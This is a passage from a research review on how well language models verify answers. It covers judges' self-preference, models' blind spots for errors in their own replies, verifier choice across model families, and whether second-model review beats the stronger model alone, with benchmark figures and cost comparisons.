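Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In the math pairs, the stronger model got about 29% of the questions wrong. The weaker model got 82% of those questions wrong, compared with 44% of all questions. It is misleading to compare how well a model judges its own wrong answers with how well it judges answers in general, because its own wrong answers come from questions it finds difficult. The difficulty of the questions may also explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor record on its own proofs in *Hard2Verify*.

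But missing knowledge can't fully explain these failures. Qwen3-8B copied the list of primes that stopped at 29 even though it was able to produce the full list.

### Do models favor their own text?

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than others would. Most research on it concerns judges, which rank or score several answers, but a verifier with the same tendency would approve too many of its own errors.

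*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how much models favor their own answers to medical questions. It compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gave the same answer. This comparison detects bias that counting first-place rankings would miss, such as when a judge ranks its own answer third but the answer deserves sixth. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the panel did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. The order of presentation and general generosity in scoring didn't explain the difference.

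When the researchers revealed the name of each answer's author, judges' bias toward their own answers shrank slightly, by about 8%, so hiding the names probably wouldn't solve the problem. Judges also favored answers from other models in their own family about as much as they favored their own. Both results suggest that judges respond to something in the text, such as a writing style or a shared view of what matters in a medical answer, rather than to knowing they wrote it.

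The panel can be wrong, however. The measure can also count a model's mistaken belief as self-preference. If a model wrongly believes that a certain drug is the standard treatment, it will recommend the drug and rank answers that recommend it highly, whoever wrote them.

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a right one may be biased, or it may be unable to tell which is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by comparing the judge's preference for its own answers with a baseline from models of similar ability. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, this correction removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. Self-preference fell from 30.6% to −5.1% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models still showed a statistically significant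 preference after the correction. Models from the Qwen2.5 family showed self-preference most consistently.

Real self-preference therefore seems to exist, but studies that don't account for the judge's ability can overstate it badly. They can also single out the wrong models, since correcting for ability considerably changed the ranking of models by bias. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased toward their own work, and sometimes more biased. A fair comparison has to account for ability, because stronger models are often right to rank their own answers first.

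In another experiment, Zhang and Shrestha gave a model its own solution and another model's, without saying which was which, and asked for a final answer to the problem. They tested both models this way on questions that exactly one of them had originally solved. The model that had been right gave the right final answer about 78% of the time, compared with only about 57% for the model that had been wrong. When the latter failed, it often repeated its original mistake.

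The model that had been right was usually the stronger of the two, and stronger models choose better regardless of who wrote the solutions. Based on the accuracies that Zhang and Shrestha report for each kind of reviewer, this difference in strength should produce a gap of about 7 points. The observed gap was about 21, so models considerably favor their own answers even when the solutions don't name their authors. This could be because they prefer familiar text or, just as plausibly, because an argument that convinced a model once convinces it again.

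### The same mistake from the user and from the model

The cleanest way to test whether a model misses a mistake because it made it, rather than because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, is to keep the mistake the same and change only who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) did this with 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before they answer. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the user's message contains only the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with the wrong answer. The two versions use the same words and differ only in the markers that show whose turn it is.

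Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message, but only 15% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. A model that recovers equally often in both cases has a blind spot of zero.

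The test used three sets of errors: 286 trivial tasks with an obviously wrong answer, 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 real mistakes from solutions that language models had written. The average blind spot was 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that let a researcher write the beginning of the reply. Each model could correct many of these errors when they came from the user, so lack of knowledge can't explain why it left them uncorrected in its own reply.

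When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake, the blind spot shrank by 89%. In two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that reflects whether text belongs to the user or to the model. Shifting the activations toward the user's side made both models correct more errors in their own replies, while a random shift of moderate size generally did little. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

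This doesn't show that self-review misses two thirds of the errors a model could catch, because the blind spot describes a model in the middle of a reply, where nothing asks it to check what it has just written. A user's message with a wrong answer in it is close to a request for correction. Tsui therefore limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation and doesn't extend it to who wrote the text. A solve-then-verify pipeline that checks the answer in a fresh call already moves it out of the model's own reply and into the input, which is the favorable condition in this experiment.

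The inserted errors were also not the tested models' own. Tsui repeated the test with mistakes that models had made themselves in mathematics and factual questions. When Tsui moved these mistakes to the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, and they might well catch more if explicitly asked to look for mistakes. Still, the figure is close to the estimated 4% for Qwen3-8B, which was asked to do so. A fresh call removes one obstacle to catching models' own errors, but in these tests the models still missed most of them.

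Earlier reasoning can also steer the check in a fresh call, because the solution is still in the verifier's input. The self-review control suggests that this happens whichever model wrote the solution. The same models kept nearly all of their right answers when they saw their own solution, but when they saw another model's wrong solution, they lost about a third of their right answers in math and more than half on knowledge questions. They tended to keep whatever answer they were shown. This tendency protects right answers, but it also means that a model can miss an error in its own solution even when it knows enough to find it.

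### What reasoning models change

In Tsui's experiments, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show little or no blind spot. Some have a negative one, meaning that they recover more often from errors in their own reply than from the same errors in a user's message. The Qwen3 models are the most informative case because the same model can run with or without this extended thinking. After an inserted error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 12% of the time without thinking, 84% with thinking, and 87% without thinking but with the word "Wait" added. The model could already correct the error but needed something to trigger the correction.

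The blind spot plausibly comes from training data. Tsui counted phrases such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in examples used to train models to follow instructions. The typical example contained none in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. A model trained only on polished answers hasn't been trained to stop and reconsider. Further training on about 5,300 reasoning examples removed three quarters of the blind spot in Llama-3.1-8B.

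A reasoning model checks its work before it answers. This improves the first answer but may leave less for a second call to do, because any remaining errors have already got past that check. In one of Zhang and Shrestha's tests, Qwen3-8B solved 482 of 500 questions with thinking on, up from 414 with it off. That left only 18 wrong answers for a second call to correct, while it could still change any of the 482 correct answers to wrong ones.

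Some of the errors that models miss in their own work are obvious. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on tasks from their own work at the research group Epoch AI, and had GPT-6 Astra run a small pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Redoing the arithmetic would not have caught the mistake, because the calculations were correct. The model needed to check whether its own set-up had caused the failures.

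### Why models reject right answers

Self-review can also lead models to reject correct answers. In Tanveer's olympiad study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected more than a third of its own correct answers. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on CommonSenseQA after reviewing its answers. Neither result would be expected if the models had a strong and consistent preference for their own text.

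Both failures make sense if we think of the verifier as scoring how likely each answer is to be wrong and flagging those that score above a threshold. How well the scores track real errors depends mostly on the model and the task, while the threshold depends heavily on the prompt. If the scores track errors poorly, a high threshold lets nearly every error through, a low one flags many correct answers, and no threshold in between avoids both problems.

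The prompts in these studies differ in how much they encourage the model to change its answer. Huang and colleagues told the model to review its previous answer and find problems with it, which implies that it has some. The request also came in the same conversation as the answer, and people seldom ask for a second look at an answer they are happy with. Zhang and Shrestha told the model that the solution might be right or wrong, and to keep it if it was right. That wording makes the existing answer the default, and in their control almost nothing changed.

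The model and the task matter too. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell only from 82.0% to 79.5% under the same kind of prompt that halved GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 lost less than a point on the math problems in GSM8K under the review that lowered its CommonSenseQA accuracy by 38 points. The wrong options in CommonSenseQA are usually somewhat plausible, so a model that has to find a problem with its choice can nearly always find one and switch to another option. A math problem has no list of tempting alternatives, and a model that doubts its answer will often redo the calculation and get the same result.

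Models also don't always change the answers they object to. Tanveer's solver kept most of the right answers that it had rejected as a verifier. Zhang and Shrestha's control counts only final answers, so a model that doubted a right solution and then confirmed it would look the same as one that never doubted it.

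## How much does the choice of verifier matter?

A model checks its own work with the same knowledge and habits it used to solve the problem, so an obvious remedy is to have a different model do the checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open-weight models from Meta's Llama 3 series, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and a DeepSeek series, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged whether their own and each other's answers were right.

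### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues rate a verifier by how much more accurate the answers it accepts are than the solver's answers in general:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − solver's accuracy

In the earlier example with 100 questions, the solver got 70 right, and the verifier accepted 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones. So 84% of the accepted answers were right, and the verifier gain was 14 points. A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, and so does one that accepts at random.

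Plain verification accuracy doesn't have this property, because a verifier that approves every answer scores exactly as well as the solver.

Verifier gain should also predict how much a solver improves if it keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore good for ranking pairs, but a solver may not improve by the full verifier gain, because more attempts can't help with problems it never gets right.

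### Same model, same family, different family

Verifier gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when the verifier was another model from the solver's family, and largest when it came from a different family. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest models tested, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Better solvers were generally more accurate verifiers, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

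Part of this pattern would appear even if family made no difference. When a strong model reviews its own answers, the solver is strong, while most of the models in other families are weaker and leave more room for improvement. A verifier's gain can't exceed 10 points if the solver is right 90% of the time, but it can reach 60 points if the solver is right 40% of the time. Lu and colleagues average over all solvers in each group without matching them for accuracy.

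Models from "different families" don't always have different developers or different original training data. The DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, and a model before post-training counts as a different family from the same model afterward.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) has better controls, but it covers only questions about medical images. The researchers took answers already known to be wrong and estimated how likely each verifier was to accept them, allowing for differences between verifiers, solvers, datasets and individual questions. Every verifier was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. So self-review seems to have a disadvantage that solver strength can't explain.

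### Measuring similarity

Lu and colleagues also measured directly how similar two models are, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each problem, they took the cosine of the angle between the lists for the two models' solutions, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. They averaged this over all problems to get the pair's similarity score. They computed scores for pairs drawn from 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with 24 pairs within families and 108 across them.

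The verifier accepted more of the solver's wrong answers when the two models were more similar. Across families, verifier gain fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

A second measure of similarity was the probability the verifier assigns to the solver's text, relative to the probability other models assign to it. Verifiers again accepted more wrong answers when this relative probability was higher. As it rose, verifier gain fell for pairs from different families (a slope of −0.183) but rose very slightly for pairs from the same family (+0.043), so the evidence for choosing a dissimilar verifier comes from the pairs from different families.

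Even there, similarity may not be the cause. Two strong models often write similar solutions because both solve the problem correctly. Such pairs make few errors, and those they do make may be hard for any verifier to spot.

### What post-training changes

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are available in versions from before and after post-training, a later stage of training that includes reinforcement learning on reasoning problems for these models. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families, especially Qwen3, also became better at verifying answers from other families. But both accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their verifier gain in self-review fell.

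Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from self-review because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Checking while solving can't explain the result for Qwen2.5, though, because that family hardly ever uses such phrases even after post-training, and its gain from self-review fell too. A simpler explanation that would cover both families is that post-trained models make fewer errors, so there are fewer for a check to correct, and that the remaining errors are harder to catch.

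### Why a strong solver's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of solver strength directly. They used 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024. Each model served as both solver and verifier on about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

When Qwen2.5-72B checked solutions to math problems, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This comparison includes only problems that every solver got wrong at least once, so the difference isn't just due to strong solvers failing on harder problems.

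A weak solver often makes visible mistakes, such as contradicting itself. A strong solver may overlook a case at the beginning and then reason correctly from there. Each step follows from the one before, so a verifier that checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model look for surface-level errors in the solutions, it found fewer as the solvers became stronger. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key may also be a factor, because they make up a larger share of the apparent errors when the solver makes few real ones.

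Problem difficulty mainly affects the false rejection rate, while the solver's strength mainly affects recall. Zhou and colleagues define difficulty by how often the 15 models solve a problem, with 64 attempts each. Verifiers accepted a steadily larger share of right answers as problems got easier, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

The reason seems to be that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. If the verifier's own solution is wrong, a correct answer looks wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained this kind of solving mistake.

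On multiple-choice questions, this habit can make a verifier less accurate than random guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every right answer. When the solver is also wrong, the two pick the same option about half the time, so the verifier rejects only about half of the wrong answers. Its balanced accuracy is about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the hardest reasoning questions, verifiers scored below 50%.

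Zhou and colleagues repeated these tests with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their extended thinking mode. Both patterns remained, although with thinking on, the models also caught more errors on easier problems.

### Which tasks are easiest to verify

In Lu and colleagues' tests, verification helped most with math problems (GSM8K and the high-school competition AIME) and logic problems (Sudoku and 3SAT). In 3SAT, the solver sets each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Verification helped less with questions on common sense, science and social science, as the asymmetry between solving and checking would predict.

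The Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells, and the 3SAT formulas had at most eight variables, so these results don't show whether models can take advantage of easy checking on problems that are hard to solve.

Review by other models helped more on tasks that models solved more often, but self-review did not. This is compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding about strong solvers, because they compared solvers on the same problems, while this result compares different tasks.

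### When a weak verifier is good enough

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o as a verifier with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between them shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when the solver was strong. But neither verifier helped much in these cases, raising the accuracy of accepted answers by about 10 points at most. On problems of medium difficulty, verification improved almost in proportion to the verifier's own solving ability (a correlation above 0.9), so those are the problems on which a stronger verifier is worth using.

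A strong verifier can also narrow the gap between a weaker solver and a stronger one. Google's Gemma-2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma-2-27B on a set of 181 fairly easy math problems. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the difference fell to 2.5 points, a reduction of about three quarters. For most pairs of solvers, across all the problems in a subject, the reduction was 30–50%. GPT-4o could presumably solve many of these problems itself, so some of this improvement may come from solving them again rather than checking the answers.

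Results are similar for more recent models checking mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open-weight models on human-graded, olympiad-level proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, but the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof three times.

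The smaller models often seemed to have the knowledge they needed. In some failures, gpt-oss-120b repeated a flawed argument and approved it. In others, it supplied a missing step itself and then passed the proof as if the solver had included it. For 137 of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 prompts led the model to the actual error. But the researchers had developed the prompts on these same proofs, and with some of the prompts the model rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

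The amount of text to check also affects how far a small model falls behind. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had 18 models judge whether a piece of work met one specific requirement. On research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, 17 of the 18 scored between 86% and 95% in balanced accuracy. On records of coding agents at work, which averaged about 49,400 tokens, the same 17 ranged from 71% to 89%. (The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which did little better than guessing on the reports.)

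### Solving ability, calibration and independence

A "better" verifier may mean one that is better at solving the task, one that strikes a better balance between accepting and rejecting answers, or one whose errors are more independent of the solver's. A model can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of a set of hard math problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both verified answers with a balanced accuracy of around 70%. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their verification scores differed by about 10 points. In Lu and colleagues' results, post-training made Qwen3 a far better solver but a less independent verifier. It became better at judging answers from other model families and worse at judging its own.

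The gap between solving and calibration is just as wide in newer models. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had 11 models write proofs of university-level theorems and judge 888 proofs that models had written and experts had graded. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Doctoral-level problems proved | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 49% | 73% | 21% |
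| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 71% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 38% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 49% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2% | 39% | 5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than gpt-oss-120b at proving theorems, but the two were almost equally good at judging proofs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved as many theorems as Claude Opus 4.8 and caught nearly twice as many flawed proofs, but it also rejected six times as many valid ones. On the 31 problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at proving also tended to be better at rejecting flawed proofs (a correlation of 0.784). Proving ability had a correlation of only 0.214 with overall verification performance, largely because some of the best provers were too strict. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections were over harmless matters such as conventional omissions or notation.

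The better balance depends on what happens after a rejection. Suppose a solver produces 1,000 proofs, of which 950 are valid. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 would reject 37 of the 50 flawed proofs and about 200 valid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 would reject 19 flawed proofs and 34 valid ones. Both would probably do better in practice, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a smaller verifier had given inconsistent verdicts.

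A model's calibration also varies with the task. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. All of them wrote checks that were too strict, accepting only 21–70% of valid solutions while rejecting 79–96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first and Claude Opus 4.8 second. So one model approved almost every valid proof it read, but wrote programs that rejected at least 30% of valid solutions.

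A verifier can also be independent without being very useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had several models review 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 shared 52% of their correct findings, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude Opus 4.6 and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also found the fewest errors, 20% on average, compared with 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.4.

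One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two by Claude Opus 4.6 found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. The study is small, and Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors, so they may not resemble the ones it makes unintentionally.

It's hard to say how independent the strongest models are of each other. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selected answers by how well they agreed with other models' answers, and this worked better on all seven benchmarks than having DeepSeek-V3.2 judge its own answers. The paper also tested a panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, and found that their errors still differed enough for agreement to be informative. But a panel adds ability as well as independence, so its advantage can't all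 be credited to independence.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Song, 2026) points the other way. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Forecasts probably overstate the problem, since an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and errors were more correlated among larger and more accurate models. If this trend holds for verification, a verifier whose errors are independent of the solver's will become harder to find as models improve.

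## Is review by a second model better than using the stronger model alone?

A strong model from a different family than the solver seems to make the best verifier. The pipeline then calls that model on every question, though, so it could have the model answer the questions itself and skip the solver. The extra call is worthwhile only if review gives better results than the better of the two models working alone.

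### What the gain over the solver hides

In Zhang and Shrestha's math tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 40.9% of the questions correctly. When Qwen3-8B reviewed its solutions, accuracy rose by 33.2 points to about 74%. Most studies report this measure, the gain over the solver. But Qwen3-8B alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the two models together, and it needed one call instead of two.

The gain over the stronger model is therefore −6.4 points. When the stronger model is the verifier, the two measures are related in a simple way:

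gain over the solver = accuracy gap between the models + gain over the stronger model

Qwen3-8B scored 39.6 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B on these questions, and 39.6 − 6.4 = 33.2. If Qwen3-8B, as the verifier, had ignored Llama-3.1-8B's work and solved every question from scratch, it would have gained the full 39.6 points over Llama-3.1-8B alone. When the weaker model is the verifier, the solver is the stronger model, so the gain over the solver alone is also the gain over the stronger model alone.

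This gives us a practical way to tell re-solving from verification, which raises accuracy above what either model reaches alone. The distinction depends on results, not on how the verifier reaches them. If Qwen3-8B finds a mistake by carefully checking Llama's steps but would also have solved the question unaided, the correction counts as re-solving, because a single call to Qwen3-8B would have produced it too. A gain over the stronger model doesn't prove careful checking either, because a weaker verifier may answer some questions correctly that the stronger solver gets wrong.

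### Results for 96 combinations

Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of models from a set of 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In each pair, the stronger model reviewed the weaker model's answers, and the weaker model reviewed the stronger model's answers. The test used 2,500 questions on mathematics, 2,500 on general knowledge, 832 on programming and 901 on reasoning, and programs graded all the answers.

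Review significantly beat the stronger model alone in only 9 of the 96 directions. When the stronger model was the verifier, review significantly improved on the solver in 42 of 48 directions, but on the stronger model alone in just one. Accuracy averaged 7.6 points above the solver's and 3.1 points below the stronger model's. When the weaker model was the verifier, review lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, with significant gains in 8 directions and significant losses in 22. The largest loss was 12 points, when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed programs by Qwen3-8B.

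The following table breaks down these averages by which model gets each question right alone. It gives the percentage of all questions that were right or wrong after review.

| Right when working alone | Stronger verifier: right after review | Stronger verifier: wrong after review | Weaker verifier: right after review | Weaker verifier: wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 40.4 | 1.9 | 40.4 | 1.9 |
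| Only the solver | 5.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Only the verifier | 8.4 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| Neither | 2.9 | 29.1 | 1.4 | 30.6 |

The stronger model scores 3 points lower as verifier than it does working alone. It gains 5.8 points on questions that only the solver had right and 2.9 on questions that neither model could solve alone, but it loses 9.8 on questions that only it would have solved and 1.9 on questions that both would have solved.

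The 2.9 points come from questions that both models got wrong on their own, so choosing between their answers could not have supplied them. Some of these gains may come from real checking, and others from a second attempt with a different prompt, which will sometimes succeed where the first failed. But the verifier also spoiled answers that both models had right, nearly two thirds as many as it gained.

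### How the verifier loses right answers

When the solver was wrong but the verifier could answer correctly alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time with stronger verifiers and 17% with weaker ones. (The table implies 46% and 19% because it gives more weight to pairs with many such questions.) A model that can solve a question alone therefore often fails to do so after reading a wrong solution.

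Anchoring on the solver's answer is the most plausible explanation. Of the right answers that verifiers lost in this way, 53% became the solver's wrong answer when the stronger model reviewed and 65% when the weaker one did. In programming, a verifier working alone never wrote exactly the same program as the solver, but after review its program was identical to the solver's on 21% of the tasks. Having a second pass doesn't explain the losses, since models rarely dropped such answers when reviewing their own work. The instruction to keep a correct solution doesn't explain them either, since verifiers did no better with a prompt that made them answer first.

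Verifiers were more likely to give up a right answer when their own solution was long or when they had assigned lower scores to the words in it. Stronger verifiers kept 54% of their right answers when their solutions were shortest and 39% when they were longest. The length of the solver's solution and the solver's confidence in it made no clear difference. These are only correlations, but verifiers seem to give up right answers when they are unsure of them rather than when the solver is convincing.

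Anchoring also protects the solver's right answers. When only the solver was right, the final answer stayed right 76% of the time with a stronger verifier and 85% with a weaker one. This matters most when the two models are about equally good. Of the nine directions that beat the stronger model alone, eight had a weaker model reviewing a stronger one, and in seven of those eight the stronger model led by no more than 7 points. Of the 26 directions with a gap under 8 points, only 7 beat the stronger model, and 7 were significantly worse. When only the solver was right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the first group and 72% in the second. The verifier's own right answers survived about equally often in both groups (23% and 25%), so review between close models succeeded by preserving the solver's right answers.

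### Choosing between two independent answers

In an average pair, the weaker model solved 7.5% of all questions while the stronger one got those same questions wrong. A perfect judge of the two answers would therefore score 7.5 points higher than the stronger model alone. To test how much of this gain a simple method could capture, Zhang and Shrestha let both models answer alone and trained a small classifier, the selector, to pick one of the two answers. The selector uses measurements such as the probabilities the models assigned to their own words, the length of each solution, and whether the two answers agree, rather than reading the solutions as a language model would.

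On average, the selector was 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone. It was significantly better in 19 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none. It was also more accurate than review, by 4.2 points when the stronger model reviewed and by 2.7 points when the weaker one did.

The researchers measured the cost of a call as the model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it reads and writes. By this measure, review cost 2.6 to 2.8 times as much as the stronger model alone, and the selector cost 1.9 times as much. Review is expensive because the verifier reads the solver's whole solution and then writes about as much as it would have written alone. Commercial providers usually charge more for writing a token than for reading one. If written tokens count four times as much, review costs 2.0 to 2.2 times as much as the stronger model alone, and the selector's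 cost advantage over review by weaker verifiers nearly disappears.

But the selector needs labelled questions, meaning ones with known answers. For math and knowledge, it was trained on 1,000 of them, separately for each pair of models. A rule that needs no labels, picking the answer whose words had the higher average log-probability, scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. Zhang and Shrestha argue that the comparison is fair, since anyone who wants to use the stronger model needs labelled questions to find out which one it is. This is only partly convincing, because ranking two models takes far fewer labels than training a selector. For two models 10 points apart that disagree about as often as these did, 100 labelled questions would identify the better one about 98% of the time.

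An external judge recovered much more. JEV, a commercial model that reads the question and both solutions and estimates the probability that each solution is right, raised accuracy to 4.1 points above the stronger model alone. It cost $0.04 to $0.21 per 1,000 questions. This shows that a model can make good use of two solutions when it only has to choose between them. However, JEV may be able to answer many of the questions itself, so part of the gain could come from a third model solving them again.

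For most users, 1.2 points is a small gain for nearly double the cost, so the stronger model alone is the better default. The selector mainly shows how wasteful review is.

### Reviewing an empty draft

The comparison with the stronger model shows whether review pays, but not which part of the process produces the gain. A verifier may do better than the solver because it is a better model, because the review prompt leads it to work differently, or because the solver's draft contains something useful. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these effects by measuring accuracy under four conditions:

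- The solver answers alone.
- The verifier answers alone, with the same prompt as the solver.
- The verifier receives the review prompt and an empty draft, which has the form of an answer but no relevant content.
- The verifier receives the review prompt and the solver's real draft.

The re-solving effect is the difference in performance between the verifier alone and the solver alone. The scaffold effect is what the verifier gains over working alone when it is given the review prompt and an empty draft. The content effect is what it gains when the real draft replaces the empty one. The three effects add up to the pipeline's gain over the solver alone. If the verifier is the stronger model, the scaffold and content effects add up to the pipeline's gain over the stronger model alone.

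The empty draft is needed because ordinary review differs from the verifier alone in two ways, the prompt and the information in it. For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft contained two vague reasons that fit any question, followed by an arbitrary answer letter. For programming tasks, it was a valid Python stub that did nothing.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with GPT-5-mini as verifier, and GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash as verifier. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (451 very difficult multiple-choice questions) and LiveCodeBench (1,054 competitive programming problems). The table gives accuracy in percent.

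| Test and verifier | Solver alone | Verifier alone | Verifier with empty draft | Verifier with real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
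| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |

On the multiple-choice tests, most of the gain comes from the verifier solving the questions again. Using Gemini 3 Flash to verify GPT-4o-mini's answers on GPQA raised the score by 54 points, but using Gemini 3 Flash alone would have raised it by 56.6. The content of the drafts made no significant difference in any of the four multiple-choice comparisons. However, GPQA has only 198 questions, so a modest effect could have been missed, and GPT-5-mini's 4.5-point gain from real drafts may well be genuine.

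Ning and colleagues also reversed the roles, having a weaker model review a stronger model's drafts, and concluded that good drafts help weak verifiers. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.6% on GPQA when it reviewed Gemini 3 Flash's drafts, compared with 34.3% alone. But Gemini 3 Flash had scored 89.9% before the review, so GPT-4o-mini's review lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points. The measured content effect may also be too large here, because the empty draft usually named a wrong answer and could have misled a weak verifier.

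### Why programming tasks gave a different result

On LiveCodeBench, one call to the stronger model with the right prompt was better than two calls. Review beat the stronger model alone by 23 and 35 points, which seems to contradict Zhang and Shrestha's results, but the verifiers scored another 3 and 8 points higher with the empty draft, a stub in place of the solver's program.

The stub raised GPT-5-mini from 61% to 87%, which is surprising. Ning and colleagues suggest that it turns the task from free problem-solving into completing a program, so the model takes more care to read the input and return something that runs. A generic stub without the function name worked almost as well, so the name wasn't what helped. However, the prompt with the stub also replaced a plain request for a solution with an instruction to review the code carefully and correct any errors, and the experiment doesn't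 separate the two effects. Neither should be credited to review by a second model, because a better prompt for the single call might achieve the same gain.

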